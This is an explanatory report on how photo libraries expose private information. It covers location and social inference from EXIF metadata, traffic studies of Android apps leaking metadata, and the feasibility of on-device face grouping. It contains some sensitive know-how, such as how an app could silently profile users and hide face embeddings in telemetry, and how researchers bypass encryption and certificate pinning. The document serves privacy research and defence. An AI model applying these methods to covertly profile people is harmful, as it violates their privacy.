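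The program could mistake a workplace for a home. For one user in the New York area, it chose what was apparently a photo studio where the user had taken many indoor portraits. *Inferring Home Location from User's Photo Collections*, an earlier paper by the same group (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2014), reports 72% accuracy within 70 m for 192 users. It gives the same 79% at one kilometre and the same margins over the simpler methods, so the two papers aren't independent confirmations. Its hourly figures are still useful for writing a rule based on night-time photos. The number of photos taken at home rose through the day until midnight, then dropped sharply. The researchers thought people still taking pictures after midnight were more likely to be at a party or a club.

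Finding someone's home town needs less data. Jahanbakhsh, King and Shoja (2012), in *They Know Where You Live!*, compared the locations of 21,219 geotagged photos posted by 31 friends of one Flickr user with the home towns on the friends' profiles. Their method groups each person's photos by linking the nearest ones first, stops when a set number of groups remains, and takes the average position of the largest group as the home town. They report a low error in 70% of cases, but the sample is very small and probably unrepresentative.

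Holiday destinations are harder to identify. In their 2015 study, Zheng and colleagues also tried to pick them out from 4,142 places that 404 users had photographed, 900 of which were real holiday destinations. At the setting that balanced precision and recall, both were 0.594, so about four in ten of the places the program labelled as holidays were wrong, and it missed about four in ten of the real ones. It missed a trip to Las Vegas because the user had taken only a few pictures there, all indoors. Zheng and colleagues also warned that foreign students visiting their families and people on business trips can look like holidaymakers.

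Photos can also reveal who knows whom, even if there are no people in them. Gizmodo reported on a study by Crandall and colleagues, who found that two people who repeatedly take pictures at the same places at about the same times are likely to know each other. Crandall doubted that people would expect this, even if they knew their locations were public. Concerts and other big events weaken the signal, because thousands of strangers take pictures there at once. This requires records from at least two people, so an app cannot do it with one phone's photos, but a company whose app uploads photo metadata from many users could.

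Other people's photos can also reveal where someone has been. Morris and colleagues wrote a script that collected about 30,000 pictures of Joe Biden from Google Images, covering 2000 to 2019. Metadata in those pictures gave a place and time for 721 days, about a tenth of the period. Few people are photographed as much as a senior politician, but an app with full access to Lena's uncle's photo library gets the time and place of every picture he has taken of her. If the app also groups faces, it has a partial record of her movements, even though she never installed it.

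Researchers now run this kind of analysis on private phone libraries, usually to help the owner. *Meandering Photo Lines* (2026) arranged one person's 20,000 smartphone photos, taken over ten years in 280 places, into a visual display using EXIF times and coordinates and some automatic grouping. Work trips and holidays stood out clearly. *PhotoBench* (2026), a test of photo search on real albums, turned coordinates into named places and timestamps into tags such as "weekend" or "Halloween", then grouped each album's pictures by time to reconstruct the owner's life. Both papers show that the steps in the Utrecht example are now routine processing, though neither measured how well an app could profile a stranger.

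### What remains without coordinates

Android's photo picker removes the coordinates by default but leaves the capture times and the device fields. The times show roughly when the owner gets up and goes to bed, and long gaps or sudden bursts suggest trips and celebrations. The device fields show when the owner bought a new phone, which might interest an advertiser. If a camera writes its serial number into the file, the number also links pictures from the same camera across different accounts.

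The pictures themselves often reveal facts that the metadata doesn't. A receipt shows a shop and a date, a work badge shows an employer, and a screenshot of a booking shows a name. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a person's life software can reconstruct from an album. Pairing real albums with a full set of facts about their owners would violate the owners' privacy, so the researchers generated 50 fictional people with about 733 pictures each, 36,659 in total. They planned which pictures would reveal which facts. Software then captioned the pictures, read the text in them and grouped the faces. Language models had to work out facts about each owner from the results, without being asked any specific questions.

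The researchers' own system, running on the language model GPT-5.4, recovered 60.6% of the 840 facts about the owners. It recovered 59.2% without metadata, which here meant the device and an approximate location, and only 34.1% without text. Removing the metadata had a larger effect on identifying people, lowering the score for finding the right individuals and matching them to the right faces from 0.48 to 0.34. The system used about seven model calls and 139 seconds per album.

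These figures come from fictional albums that are unusually easy to read, with text in 82.4% of the pictures. When ten volunteers each checked 200 of their own photos, the median share with text was 17%. The score also counts the facts a system finds without fully penalising the false ones it adds. Still, the volunteers' albums contained the same kind of evidence. Each volunteer listed 12 facts about themselves that their photos revealed, and 101 of the 120 facts depended on several pictures together, with a median of four. Checking photos one at a time before sharing them would therefore miss most of what an album reveals.

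*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) presents a system that combines a model that describes pictures with one that reasons across all of them. The system profiled a person from a collection of images in about 3.5 minutes, while human analysts took 11.5 minutes on average. At that rate, one analyst would need nearly five working weeks to profile a thousand people, while a program can profile many people at once.

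Software can also use what a picture shows to work out where it was taken. Older methods compared a new picture with a large collection of pictures from known places. In *Where to be wary* (2016), the better of two such systems correctly placed nearly 12% of the test photos, using limits of 100 m and 1 km for a correct answer. It therefore failed to locate most pictures when they were considered one at a time.

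An app with library access has many pictures to work with. *Protecting Geolocation Privacy of Photo Collections* (2019) describes a classifier that located single images with only moderate accuracy but became much more accurate when its guesses were combined for a whole set, even a set of just 16 pictures. The gain was largest for random sets and considerably smaller for albums that users had made themselves, because one photographer tends to take many similar pictures in similar surroundings. An ordinary library looks more like those albums, so the results for random sets overstate the risk for most people.

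General-purpose AI models can now locate photos without a special collection of reference pictures. Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*, describe earlier work in which such models located photos without being trained to. The researchers built an app that showed people which landmarks and other details a widely available model could use to find the place, and let them blur or crop those details before posting. Nineteen iPhone users tried it for two weeks and became more aware of the risk. The study did not measure how far off the model's guesses were.

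Ma and colleagues also cite an experiment that seems to point the other way. Sixty people tried to locate pictures with either an ordinary search engine or one built on a language model, and those using the ordinary one were more accurate. But more than half of the people using the language model reported trouble phrasing their questions. An app doesn't have this problem, because its developer can write one good question and send it with every picture.

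Editing a picture helps somewhat to hide where it was taken. In another experiment that Ma and colleagues cite, filters and cropping hid the location of up to 19% of the images that software could otherwise locate. But people who share a whole library will rarely edit each picture first.

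## What traffic studies found about metadata leaving the phone

In three projects published between 2018 and 2024, researchers recorded the data that thousands of Android apps sent from the phone. They found that many apps leave the metadata in photos that users choose to share, and that one photo service copied coordinates from the photo library and sent them to its own server. It is still unknown how many apps quietly collect the locations of a whole library, because none of the tests were suited to measuring that.

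### How researchers intercept an app's traffic

In static analysis, researchers unpack an Android app's installation file, read its list of permissions, and convert the compiled code into a searchable form. They might look for calls to Android's EXIF functions, or for an error message found in only one company's code library.

An app's code can differ widely from its observed behaviour. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon, Feal and colleagues found code in 12,408 Android apps for reading a phone's network hardware address while bypassing the permission check. In tests, they saw only 42 apps use it without permission. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, also misses code that an app loads while running. About 30% of Android apps load code this way, according to research they cite.

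To see what an app sends, researchers have to get past its encryption. An app normally checks that the server has a certificate from an authority the phone trusts. Researchers add their own authority to the phone's list, so their proxy can pose as each side to the other and read the traffic. Some apps accept only particular certificates, a defence called certificate pinning, and refuse to connect through the proxy. Researchers have tools that disable this check, but they don't work on every app.

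Researchers then have to find a few values in a large amount of traffic. They make this easier by choosing or recording the values beforehand, for instance by planting a photo with known coordinates or noting the phone's identifiers. Apps often disguise the data they send. Reardon and colleagues found text in base64, a common encoding, that apps had reversed or encoded several times. They therefore searched for many encoded versions of each value as well as the value itself.

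Researchers also need a way to operate the apps they test. Android's developer tools include Monkey, a program that taps and swipes at random. It can test thousands of apps unattended, but it can't log in to an account and rarely completes a task that requires several steps in order.

### Decoy photos and the Shutterfly case

Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptispy*, looked for apps that upload pictures, sound or video without telling the user. They collected 17,260 apps from Google Play and three Chinese app stores, used static analysis to pick 9,100 likely candidates, and used Monkey to run each one on a real phone for up to 16 minutes.

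Before each test, the researchers put two decoy pictures of the computer scientist Grace Hopper, a video and a sound clip into the phone's usual media folders. If a decoy left the phone when nobody had pressed an upload button, the app was collecting files on its own. They took a screenshot every second to check what Monkey had pressed. Their software searched the traffic for the bytes that media files start with, such as FF D8 FF for JPEG pictures.

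Several photo editors sent pictures to the cloud for processing without explicitly saying so in their privacy policies. The researchers also found that code libraries inside apps could record the screen without any permission. No app sent sound recordings. SlashGear's *Is my phone recording me?* reported 12 suspicious apps, or 0.077% of the sample. That percentage appears to be based on all 15,627 Google Play apps, including many that the researchers never ran. The 12 apps are about 0.13% of the 9,100 they did run.

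Reardon and colleagues searched for particular data instead of media files. They ran 252,864 versions of 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store for ten minutes each on phones with a modified Android 6. When an app sent data that it had no permission to read, they reverse-engineered the app to find out how it had obtained the data.

Reardon and colleagues found seventy apps that sent a location without holding a location permission. Most had received it from advertising services, which had probably estimated it from the phone's internet address. Only Shutterfly, a photo service, had taken it from pictures. Its app read the EXIF fields of photos in the library and sent them to the company's server in a record with labelled latitude and longitude. The researchers wrote that Shutterfly might not have meant to get around the permission system and might not have used the locations.

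MacSurfer's *More than 1,000 Android apps harvest data even after you deny permissions*, a copy of a July 2019 CNET report, includes Shutterfly's reply. A spokeswoman said that the company gathered location data only with explicit permission. The company also said in a statement that it used the data to categorise pictures and suggest products, in accordance with its privacy policy and the Android developer agreement. The remaining dispute was over what counts as permission, since on Android 6 an app with storage access could read the coordinates in photos even if the user had refused the location permission.

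Some press reports greatly overstated the finding. PhoneArena's *As many as 1,325 Android apps access your location data* reported that up to 1,325 apps had code to take location data from photo metadata and Wi-Fi connections. That number covers every method in the study, including several for reading phone identifiers. The researchers saw only one app take location data from photos.

Reardon and colleagues reported their findings to Google in September 2018, and Google promised that the next version of Android would hide the location in photos from apps. Android 10 did so through the ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission. The researchers objected that this would help only people whose phones could get the new version.

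### MetaLeak's results

The MetaLeak project tested apps on phones that already had this protection. Nguyen's doctoral thesis at the University of Insubria in Italy, *Privacy Compliance Analysis in Mobile and Wearable Applications* (2025), describes the project in detail. The team finished collecting apps in March 2023 and tested the 5,000 most installed of them on virtual phones running Android 12 and 13.

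The 20 testers, all computer science students, each tested 250 apps using the same picture, whose EXIF fields held known values. For each app, a tester granted the storage and internet permissions, opened the picture and uploaded it, usually to a folder on the tester's Google Drive. If the proxy couldn't decrypt the traffic, a script downloaded the picture from Google Drive and checked which fields remained.

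| Outcome | Share | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| App did not install | 18.7% | 935 |
| App did not run, or the tester could not complete the upload | 9.6% | 480 |
| No sensitive metadata in the traffic | 49.8% | 2,490 |
| At least one sensitive field in the traffic | 21.9% | 1,095 |

More than a quarter of the apps therefore never reached the real test. Of the 3,585 that did, 31% sent sensitive metadata.

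The team looked for five fields. The phone's model and brand each appeared in the traffic of 1,055 apps, the date and time in 1,043, the software in 998 and the GPS coordinates in 680. The thesis elsewhere calls the software field a serial number, but its results list software, so they don't show that apps sent serial numbers. Almost all of the 1,095 apps sent four or five of the fields, and only 24 sent just one.

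These apps are not typical of what people have on their phones. About 80% came from Google Play's photography category and 11% from beauty and art, while only four were social apps. A third of the apps that sent metadata were selfie or make-up apps. Some very popular apps also sent it, including Gmail, Google Photos, Dropbox and OneDrive, which sent all five fields.

Nguyen then checked the 680 apps that sent coordinates against their Data Safety sections on Google Play, where developers have had to declare since July 2022 what data their apps collect. Only about 71 declared that they collected location data. Of the other 609, about 414 declared other kinds of data, 177 stated that they collected nothing, and 18 gave no information.

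### What the 21.9% measures

MetaLeak's testers chose the picture and pressed the upload button themselves, so the result shows how many apps fail to remove metadata from a picture the user is sharing. It is not evidence that any app searched the library on its own.

In many tests the coordinates also went to a place the user controls. If a gallery app only passed the picture on to the tester's own Google Drive, its developer may never have received the coordinates. A developer who declared no collection may therefore have been telling the truth, which weakens the comparison with the Data Safety declarations. Other developers may have ticked "photos" and assumed that this covered everything in the file. OneDrive, for example, declared photos and videos but not location. Users reading such a declaration would still have no reason to suspect that it covered their location.

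Some apps are meant to send metadata. Ente, for example, treated it as a fault when its backup app stopped uploading metadata in 2022. MetaLeak would have counted those uploads as a leak when the app was working as intended.

Facebook is a better example of a company receiving the data. When a tester uploaded the picture through the Facebook app, the proxy recorded the app sending the coordinates to a photo-metadata address on Facebook's servers. The address contains the words "spherical media", which suggests a feature for 360-degree pictures. The traffic doesn't show whether Facebook kept the coordinates or used them for anything else.

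Android now protects photo coordinates with the ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission, so Nguyen's claim that no Android permission protects EXIF metadata is out of date on this point. Yet 680 apps could send coordinates after testers had knowingly granted only storage and internet access. The testers probably granted more than they realised, because an app that declares ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION gets it along with storage access. An app might also have opened the picture through the general file browser. The thesis doesn't record which happened.

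Android's location protection also appears to have worked for some apps. Of the 1,095 apps, 415 sent no coordinates, and at most 24 of those sent only one field. So at least 391 apps, including Google Drive and Snapchat, must have sent the date, model, brand and software but no coordinates, which is what remains when Android removes the location. This isn't proof, because an app that deletes only the coordinates before sending a picture would produce the same result.

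Apps may well send coordinates unintentionally, because a developer who uploads a picture unchanged sends its metadata without writing any code for it. Nguyen treats the sending as intentional because Google classes location as sensitive data, but the thesis's own findings suggest a more ordinary cause. Of the 1,095 apps, 819 handled EXIF fields with one of two standard Google components, and neither has a function for removing all the metadata at once.

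Reardon and colleagues found one app where MetaLeak found 680, and their method helps explain the difference. They tested apps by random tapping, which seldom selects a photo and shares it, and they counted only apps without a location permission. They also searched decoded traffic for the phone's location, which could miss locations stored in a different format. Shutterfly, the app they found, sent labelled coordinates. Inside a JPEG, however, EXIF stores the latitude of the Utrecht photo, 52.0907, as 52 degrees, 5 minutes and 26.52 seconds, in binary fractions, so a search for "52.0907" would probably miss it. These limits explain the difference better than Nguyen's suggestion that they looked only at locations going to untrusted advertising domains, since Shutterfly was sending its data to its own company's server.

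MetaLeak needs a person for every test, which makes it too slow to check an app store. Nguyen's follow-up, ALIBIS, extracts the code in an app that handles EXIF fields and determines, partly with a language model, whether that code keeps or removes each field. Tested against MetaLeak's results, it was 87% accurate, and about one in nine of its warnings was false. Like MetaLeak, it is limited to estimating what happens to pictures that the user shares.

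The apps in MetaLeak are now more than three years old. Google Play has since pushed many developers towards the system photo picker, which removes coordinates by default, so a new test might find fewer apps that send them. Nguyen's later project, WearLeak, tested 1,000 popular smartwatch apps and found that 67.5% did not follow their declared data practices, but it measured personal data of all kinds.

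These projects produced no comparable figure for iPhones. SlashGear reported in 2018 that Pan and colleagues planned to study iPhone apps next. The Android numbers can't be assumed to hold for iPhones, because iOS doesn't remove coordinates when an app with access to a photo reads it. If iPhone developers are equally careless, a test like MetaLeak could find a larger share of apps sending the location.

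### What traffic cannot show

Pan and colleagues found a serious limitation in their method when they tested it on apps they expected to upload audio. The voice assistants Hound and Robin converted speech to text on the phone and uploaded the text instead, so a search for audio files missed it.

An app can do the same with photos. Suppose it groups the faces in a library and finds 12 people who appear often. One embedding for each person comes to 12 × 2,048 = 24,576 bytes, roughly a hundredth of the size of one photo. The times and coordinates of 10,000 photos, at 12 bytes per photo, come to 120,000 bytes. A conclusion, such as that the user has a small child, takes almost no space. An app could hide any of these among the usage statistics it sends anyway.

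The proxy removes only the encryption of the connection. If the app has also encrypted the data itself, researchers have to find the key. Reardon and colleagues often found it, because developers had written it into the app. A few code libraries generated a new key each time, so the researchers had to modify Android's encryption functions to read the data.

Even in unencrypted traffic, researchers can't search for embeddings the way they search for planted coordinates, because they don't know in advance which numbers an app's neural network will compute from a face. They would have to extract the network from the app, run it on a planted photo and search the traffic for the result. None of the three projects did this.

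The table shows what each test could have caught:

| What the app does | Pan and colleagues | Reardon and colleagues | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a picture that nobody chose | Yes | Unlikely | Only by chance, during the test upload |
| Sends a list of coordinates from the library | No | Yes, if the app lacks a location permission | Only by chance, during the test upload |
| Leaves EXIF fields in a picture the user shares | Finds the picture, doesn't check the fields | Unlikely | Yes |
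| Sends face embeddings | No | No | No |
| Analyses photos and sends nothing | No | No | No |

Pan and colleagues left out what apps do in the background. They used real phones because some apps behave differently when they detect a virtual one. Reardon and colleagues called their counts lower bounds, partly because Monkey misses parts of many apps.

To better test for silent collection, researchers would fill a phone with photos that have distinctive coordinates, give the app full access and leave it running for several days. They would then search the traffic for those coordinates in every encoding they could think of. This could catch an app that behaves like DetectLocations and sends what it finds to a server.

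## Whether a phone can run face recognition on a whole photo library

A recent phone can find, embed and group the faces in a library of 10,000 photos in about six to twelve minutes of computing, without sending anything to a server. Computing the embeddings used to be the obstacle, but it now takes seconds. The phone spends most of the time opening the pictures and finding the faces in them. Several gallery apps already do this.

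### Why early models were too heavy

A neural network's parameters, the values it learned in training, determine how much storage and memory it needs. Its operations are the calculations it performs on each face. A ResNet-50 trained with ArcFace, a typical large recognition model, has 43.6 million parameters and needs 6.3 billion operations per face. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up 174 MB, the same size as the recognition model used by Immich, a photo gallery people run on their own servers.

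Phones of the mid-2010s struggled to run similar networks. *Cloud-based or On-device*, a 2017 study of phones running general image-recognition networks, found that even the fastest method on the phone took three times as long as an ordinary cloud server. Apple started using a neural network for face detection in iOS 10 (2016), according to its *An On-device Deep Neural Network for Face Detection*. Apple's engineers, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple's latest Machine Learning Journal entry talks face detection, Vision framework*, said the models took up storage and memory, competed with other running apps, and had to get through a large library without heating the phone.

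Phones have since become much faster. In a test by Setyawan and colleagues, a ResNet-50 took 3.76 milliseconds per face on an iPhone 15 Pro, although they call running one on small devices impractical. Part of the reason for the speed is the Neural Engine, a section of the iPhone's chip built for neural networks. Apple reports that its face model ran eight times faster there than an equivalent model on the graphics processor. On a new iPhone, a developer doesn't need a small model for speed. Small models still matter for older phones, and because most people would wonder why an app needed an extra 174 MB download.

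### Depthwise convolution

The basic step in most image networks is the convolution, which slides small filters across a grid of numbers. The grid has many layers, called channels, each recording a different kind of feature. An ordinary filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 cells in all the channels at once. With 128 input channels and 128 output channels, the convolution takes 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 multiplications at every position.

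Depthwise convolution splits the work into two steps. First, it applies a separate 3 by 3 filter to each of the 128 channels, which takes 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 multiplications at each position. Then filters one cell wide mix the channels, which takes another 128 × 128 = 16,384. The total is 17,536, about an eighth of what a standard convolution needs. On a grid of 14 by 14 cells, this reduces the count from 28.9 million multiplications to 3.4 million. The network loses some flexibility, because no single filter can detect a pattern across space and channels together.

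MobileFaceNet (2018) built a face recogniser from such blocks. FaceLiVTv2 (Setyawan and colleagues, April 2026) and Apple's network for Photos also use depthwise convolutions.

FaceLiVTv2 saves more time through reparameterisation. During training, it runs two filters and a shortcut side by side, which helps it learn. Afterwards, the developer combines the three into one filter that gives exactly the same output. In *FaceLiVT*, Setyawan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit on an earlier version. The time per face rose from 0.47 to 0.50 milliseconds when they left the shortcut unmerged, and to 0.60 when they left a normalisation step separate from the filters. The number of operations stayed the same in both cases, so it doesn't reliably predict speed on its own.

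### Linear attention

A 3 by 3 filter sees only a small neighbourhood. To relate distant parts of a face, such as an eye and the opposite corner of the mouth, newer networks use attention, which lets every cell of the grid draw on every other cell. In full self-attention, the network works out afresh for each picture how strongly each cell should draw on each of the others. For *N* cells and *C* channels, this costs

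$$4NC^2+2N^2C$$

multiplications. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 192 channels, that comes to about 8.1 million.

FaceLiVTv2's linear attention skips this calculation. It learns a table of weights during training and applies it unchanged to every face, which takes only *N*²*C* multiplications, or 0.46 million on the same grid. Alignment puts the eyes and mouth in about the same cells every time, which is probably why a fixed table works for faces. Despite the name, the number of multiplications still grows with the square of the number of cells, so the network uses linear attention only in its last two stages, where the grids have 49 and 16 cells.

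In the 2025 version, replacing full attention with an earlier form of linear attention cut the medium-sized network's time per face from 1.11 to 0.67 milliseconds but slightly reduced its accuracy.

### Training with a margin

Depthwise convolution and linear attention make a network cheaper. Margin training gets more accuracy out of whatever size remains. ArcFace, published in 2018, is the best-known method. It gives each person in the training set an anchor, a list of numbers that marks the centre of that person's faces. For each training picture, it then computes a penalty:

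$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{\,s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\,s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here *θ<sub>y</sub>* is the angle between the picture's embedding and the right person's anchor, and each *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the angle to another person's anchor. The scale *s* is usually 64, and the margin *m* is usually 0.5 radians (about 28.6 degrees). Training adjusts the network to make *L* as small as possible.

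Suppose a picture of Lena lies 40 degrees from her anchor and 60 degrees from her uncle's, with no one else in the training set. Without the margin, Lena already scores higher, because cos 40° is 0.77 and cos 60° is 0.5. The penalty is practically zero, so the network would learn almost nothing more from the picture. With the margin, ArcFace treats the angle to Lena's anchor as 68.6 degrees, whose cosine is only 0.36. Her uncle now scores higher, and the penalty is about 8.7. The network has to bring the picture within 31.4 degrees of Lena's anchor before she scores higher again. Repeated over millions of pictures, this packs each person's faces tightly together and leaves gaps between people.

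According to Apple, training a small modern network with ArcFace's margin from the start can fail to converge, so developers often add the margin only in a final round of training. Apple avoided the problem by giving more weight to hard examples, where another person's anchor lies too close to the picture. Setyawan and colleagues tried both ArcFace and CosFace, a close relative that subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle.

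An app doesn't need the anchors, which would take up about 740 MB for the 360,232 people in FaceLiVTv2's training set. The developer discards them after training and ships only the network.

### Speed on an iPhone 15 Pro

Setyawan and colleagues converted FaceLiVTv2 and its competitors to Apple's format for neural networks and timed them on an iPhone 15 Pro running iOS 26. The last column shows each model's time per face multiplied by 15,000.

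| Network | Parameters | Operations per face | Time per face | 15,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLiVTv2, largest version | 8.5 million | 309 million | 0.71 ms | 11 s |
| MobileFaceNet | 0.99 million | 440 million | 0.77 ms | 12 s |
| EdgeFace-S | 3.6 million | 306 million | 9.89 ms | 2 min 28 s |
| ResNet-50 with ArcFace | 43.6 million | 6.3 billion | 3.76 ms | 56 s |
| ResNet-200 | 118.8 million | 23.5 billion | 12.24 ms | 3 min 4 s |

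The largest network they tried, with 271.6 million parameters, ran out of memory.

EdgeFace-S needs almost the same number of operations as FaceLiVTv2 but took 14 times as long on the phone. On an ordinary desktop processor the two were close, at 2.90 and 2.40 milliseconds, so the gap comes from how EdgeFace runs on the phone. A likely cause, described in *Ente's ML is now faster* (Laurens, 2026), is that a phone's accelerator supports only some types of calculation and passes the rest back to the main processor. A model that switches between the two is often slower than one that runs on only one of them. Ente, the photo backup company, had to rewrite parts of its models for this reason, including 33 steps in its face embedding model.

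The same group's 2025 paper lists MobileFaceNet with 2.0 million parameters and 933 million operations, about double the figures in the table, but with the same time of 0.77 milliseconds. One of the papers may be describing a different version. Either way, the network takes less than a millisecond per face.

Companies that sell or use face recognition report speeds in the same range. Apple's model for Photos took under 4 milliseconds per face on the iPhones of 2021. *Under 10 Milliseconds*, by Realeyes, which sells face verification, reports 2.7 to 3.0 milliseconds for the embedding step on the accelerators of a Samsung S24 and an iPhone 15. InsightFace claims that *InspireFace* takes under 2 milliseconds on an iPhone 13 for detection, alignment and embedding together. At 4 milliseconds per face, the slowest of these speeds, 15,000 faces take a minute.

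### The time for 10,000 photos

For a library of 10,000 photos containing 15,000 faces, FaceLiVTv2 would compute the embeddings in about 11 seconds, at 0.71 ms per face. The embeddings would take up 30.7 MB at 2,048 bytes each, about the space of perhaps fifteen photos.

Comparing each of the 15,000 faces with every other takes about 112.5 million comparisons (15,000 × 14,999 / 2). Each comparison multiplies 512 pairs of numbers, which makes about 58 billion multiplications in total. Computing the embeddings takes 4.6 trillion operations, so the comparisons add only about 1% to the arithmetic.

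The app first has to decode each compressed photo into pixels. Assuming 30 milliseconds per 12-megapixel picture, a realistic speed for a recent iPhone, decoding the library takes five minutes. Pictures of 48 megapixels take longer. Research on other small devices also suggests that decoding is the slow part. *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) timed a ResNet-50 on a small computer board, using images far smaller than phone photos. Preparing the images took up to 64% of the total time, and decoding took 53% to 87% of that preparation time, depending on image size.

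Face detection runs on every photo, including those without people. Google reports that its small face detector takes 2.94 milliseconds on the main processor of a Pixel 6, a phone from 2021. In Qualcomm's *Profile Job Results* (2026), a detector from the same Google toolkit took 0.29 milliseconds on the neural processor of a Samsung Galaxy S26, and a compressed version took 3.41 milliseconds on an older board.

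These times flatter the detectors, because they work on a picture shrunk to 128 or 256 pixels on a side. In a photo 4,032 pixels wide, a face 200 pixels wide would shrink to 6 or 13 pixels, and the detector would probably miss it. Gallery apps need a detector with a larger input. Qualcomm lists one from the YOLO5Face family, the kind Ente uses, that takes pictures of 640 by 640 pixels, where the same face would be 32 pixels wide. Realeyes gives 2.8 to 6.7 milliseconds for detection on an accelerator, which seems a more reasonable figure for the estimate:

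| Step | Time for each | Whole library |
|---|---|---|
| Decode 10,000 photos | 30 ms (assumed) | 5 min |
| Detect faces in 10,000 photos | 2.8–6.7 ms | 28–67 s |
| Embed 15,000 faces | 0.71 ms | 11 s |
| Compare all pairs of faces | under a microsecond | Probably a few seconds at most |

The total is about six minutes, which is probably optimistic, since Realeyes designs its software for a face held up to a camera.

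A more cautious estimate comes from Ente's app, which does this work on real libraries. According to Laurens, running all of its models takes about 40 milliseconds per photo on a recent iPhone, or nearly seven minutes for 10,000 photos. That includes a model for searching photos by description, which face recognition doesn't need. Decoding the photos adds five minutes, for a total of about twelve. Before Ente's September 2026 update, its models were ten times slower and would have taken over an hour.

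### How Apple Photos groups faces

Once an app has the embeddings, it has to group them by person without letting one chance match, like the one between Lena and her uncle, merge two people's groups. Apple has described how the system it introduced in iOS 15 (2021) does this.

Photos first finds faces and upper bodies in each picture and pairs them up. Separate networks compute one embedding for the face and another for the upper body, which mostly captures clothing. In a first pass, the system compares each new face with the average of each existing group and joins them only if they are very close, because it can't undo a join made at this stage. This produces many small groups, most containing only one person. If 15,000 faces ended up in 1,500 groups, this pass would need at most 22.5 million comparisons, a fifth of the 112.5 million needed to compare all pairs.

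Photos uses the upper body to recognize people only within what Apple calls a moment, a set of pictures grouped by time and place. If Lena turns her back to the camera to cut her birthday cake, Photos can still put that picture in her group, because another picture from a minute earlier shows both her face and her yellow dress. It ignores the dress in pictures from the following week. Photo metadata therefore improves face recognition, and an app with full access can use the same times and places.

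In the second pass, Photos uses only faces and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest median distance between their members. For example, one group might have three pictures of Lena and another two of her in sunglasses, with distances between them of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.90, the last because of a blurred picture. The median is 0.325 and the average is 0.40, so with a merging limit of 0.35, Photos correctly joins the groups using the median but would keep them apart using the average. When two groups would need many comparisons, Photos takes a random sample of them.

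This sorting typically runs overnight while the phone is charging. Photos then selects which groups to show as people, based mainly on the size of the groups, the distances within and between them, and any corrections by the user. It can add a new face without repeating the sorting. It keeps several typical faces from each group, finds the combination of them that best reproduces the new face, and assigns the face to the group that contributes most.

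Some detected "faces" are patterns in wallpaper or are too blurred to use, and if kept they would gradually make the groups less accurate. Apple used pictures without faces to train an extra part of its network to estimate how reliable each embedding is, and it filters out the unreliable ones.

### Gallery apps from other developers

Apple's Photos is weak evidence of what an ordinary app can do, because Apple controls the phone's hardware and software, so Ente is better evidence. *Machine Learning*, Ente's technical description, explains that a YOLO5Face model finds the faces, the app aligns them, and MobileFaceNet computes the embeddings. Ente then groups them in chronological order, using a method that gives the same groups whether the photos arrive all at once or in batches. It also records how blurred each face is, to avoid bad matches.

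Face recognition in Ente is off by default. According to Ente's *Search and Discovery*, the models can be a download of around 300 MB, but most of that is probably for searching by description, since MobileFaceNet needs only about 4 MB. The same page describes a Gallery Mode in which the app can analyse photos on the phone while the user is signed out, so it needs only access to the photos, not an account or a copy of them on a server.

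Ente's results do leave the phone, in encrypted form. The app copies them to the user's other devices through Ente's servers, and Ente says it can't decrypt them. A user guide, also called *Machine Learning*, describes this encrypted copying a few lines after stating that photos and machine-learning data are never sent to Ente's servers.

Much smaller teams have built similar apps. *Nami* describes a photo gallery for Sailfish OS, a little-used alternative to Android, that the developer nicosouv wrote with AI coding tools. The first releases, from July 2026, scan the whole gallery and group the faces without using the network. The app, including both models, is a 40 MB download. Face Gallery, an Android app, is also advertised as grouping faces entirely on the phone. Arm, the chip designer, published a demonstration that adds local face matching to Aves, an open-source gallery, so a user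 can ask for an album of all the photos of one person.

Some apps use much larger models. Arca downloads a 261 MB ArcFace-type model to each user's device. For a long time, model size was a reason not to build such features. Google's *Case study Zyl shrinks their app* describes a photo app that scanned users' libraries on the phone to pick out memories. Its own 200 MB model slowed the app down, so the developers switched to Google's ready-made face detection and image labelling, which halved the app's size.

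Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. One of Apple's scene-recognition models has 16 million parameters and takes up 16.4 MB, about one byte per parameter. At that rate, FaceLiVTv2 would take up about 9 MB, which would add little to an app's size.

### Battery, heat and older phones

None of these developers publishes figures for battery use. If the phone drew 5 watts (an assumed figure) throughout a twelve-minute scan, it would use 1 watt-hour, or about 8% of an iPhone 15 Pro's battery. A user might notice that much drain in twelve minutes, especially if the phone also got warm. Ente adjusts its processing to the phone's temperature, its battery level and how actively the phone is in use.

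An app can, however, spread the scan over many sessions. Decoding a photo and running Ente's models on it takes about 70 milliseconds, so an app could process 200 photos in 14 seconds each time the user opens it and finish a library of 10,000 photos after 50 visits. After that, 20 new photos a day would take less than two seconds to process.

The first scan is harder for honest apps, because their developers want it to finish quickly. Ente advises users to keep the app open during the first indexing and to index large libraries on a desktop computer. It warns that a large library might slow the app down on phones with 4 to 6 GB of memory. For the weakest phones, it offers a lite version that uses results computed on another device.

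Phones without a fast accelerator can still do the work. Realeyes measured 12.9 to 23 milliseconds for detection and 35 to 49 for the embedding on the main processors of the Samsung S24 and iPhone 15. At those speeds, this library would take 11 to 16 minutes, plus decoding. An older processor might take several times as long, but would still finish overnight. Google's *Meet Gallery Go* advertises a gallery app for cheap phones that works offline and, in some countries, groups faces.

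Older and unusual phones also cause errors that are hard to notice. According to Laurens, a graphics driver can occasionally return plausible but wrong numbers while reporting success. He adds that a small mistake in preparing the pictures produces embeddings that look normal but match badly. Ente runs a test calculation each time it loads a model and falls back to the main processor if the result is wrong. A developer who skipped this test would get worse face groups on some phones and might never find out.

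### Pictures held only in the cloud

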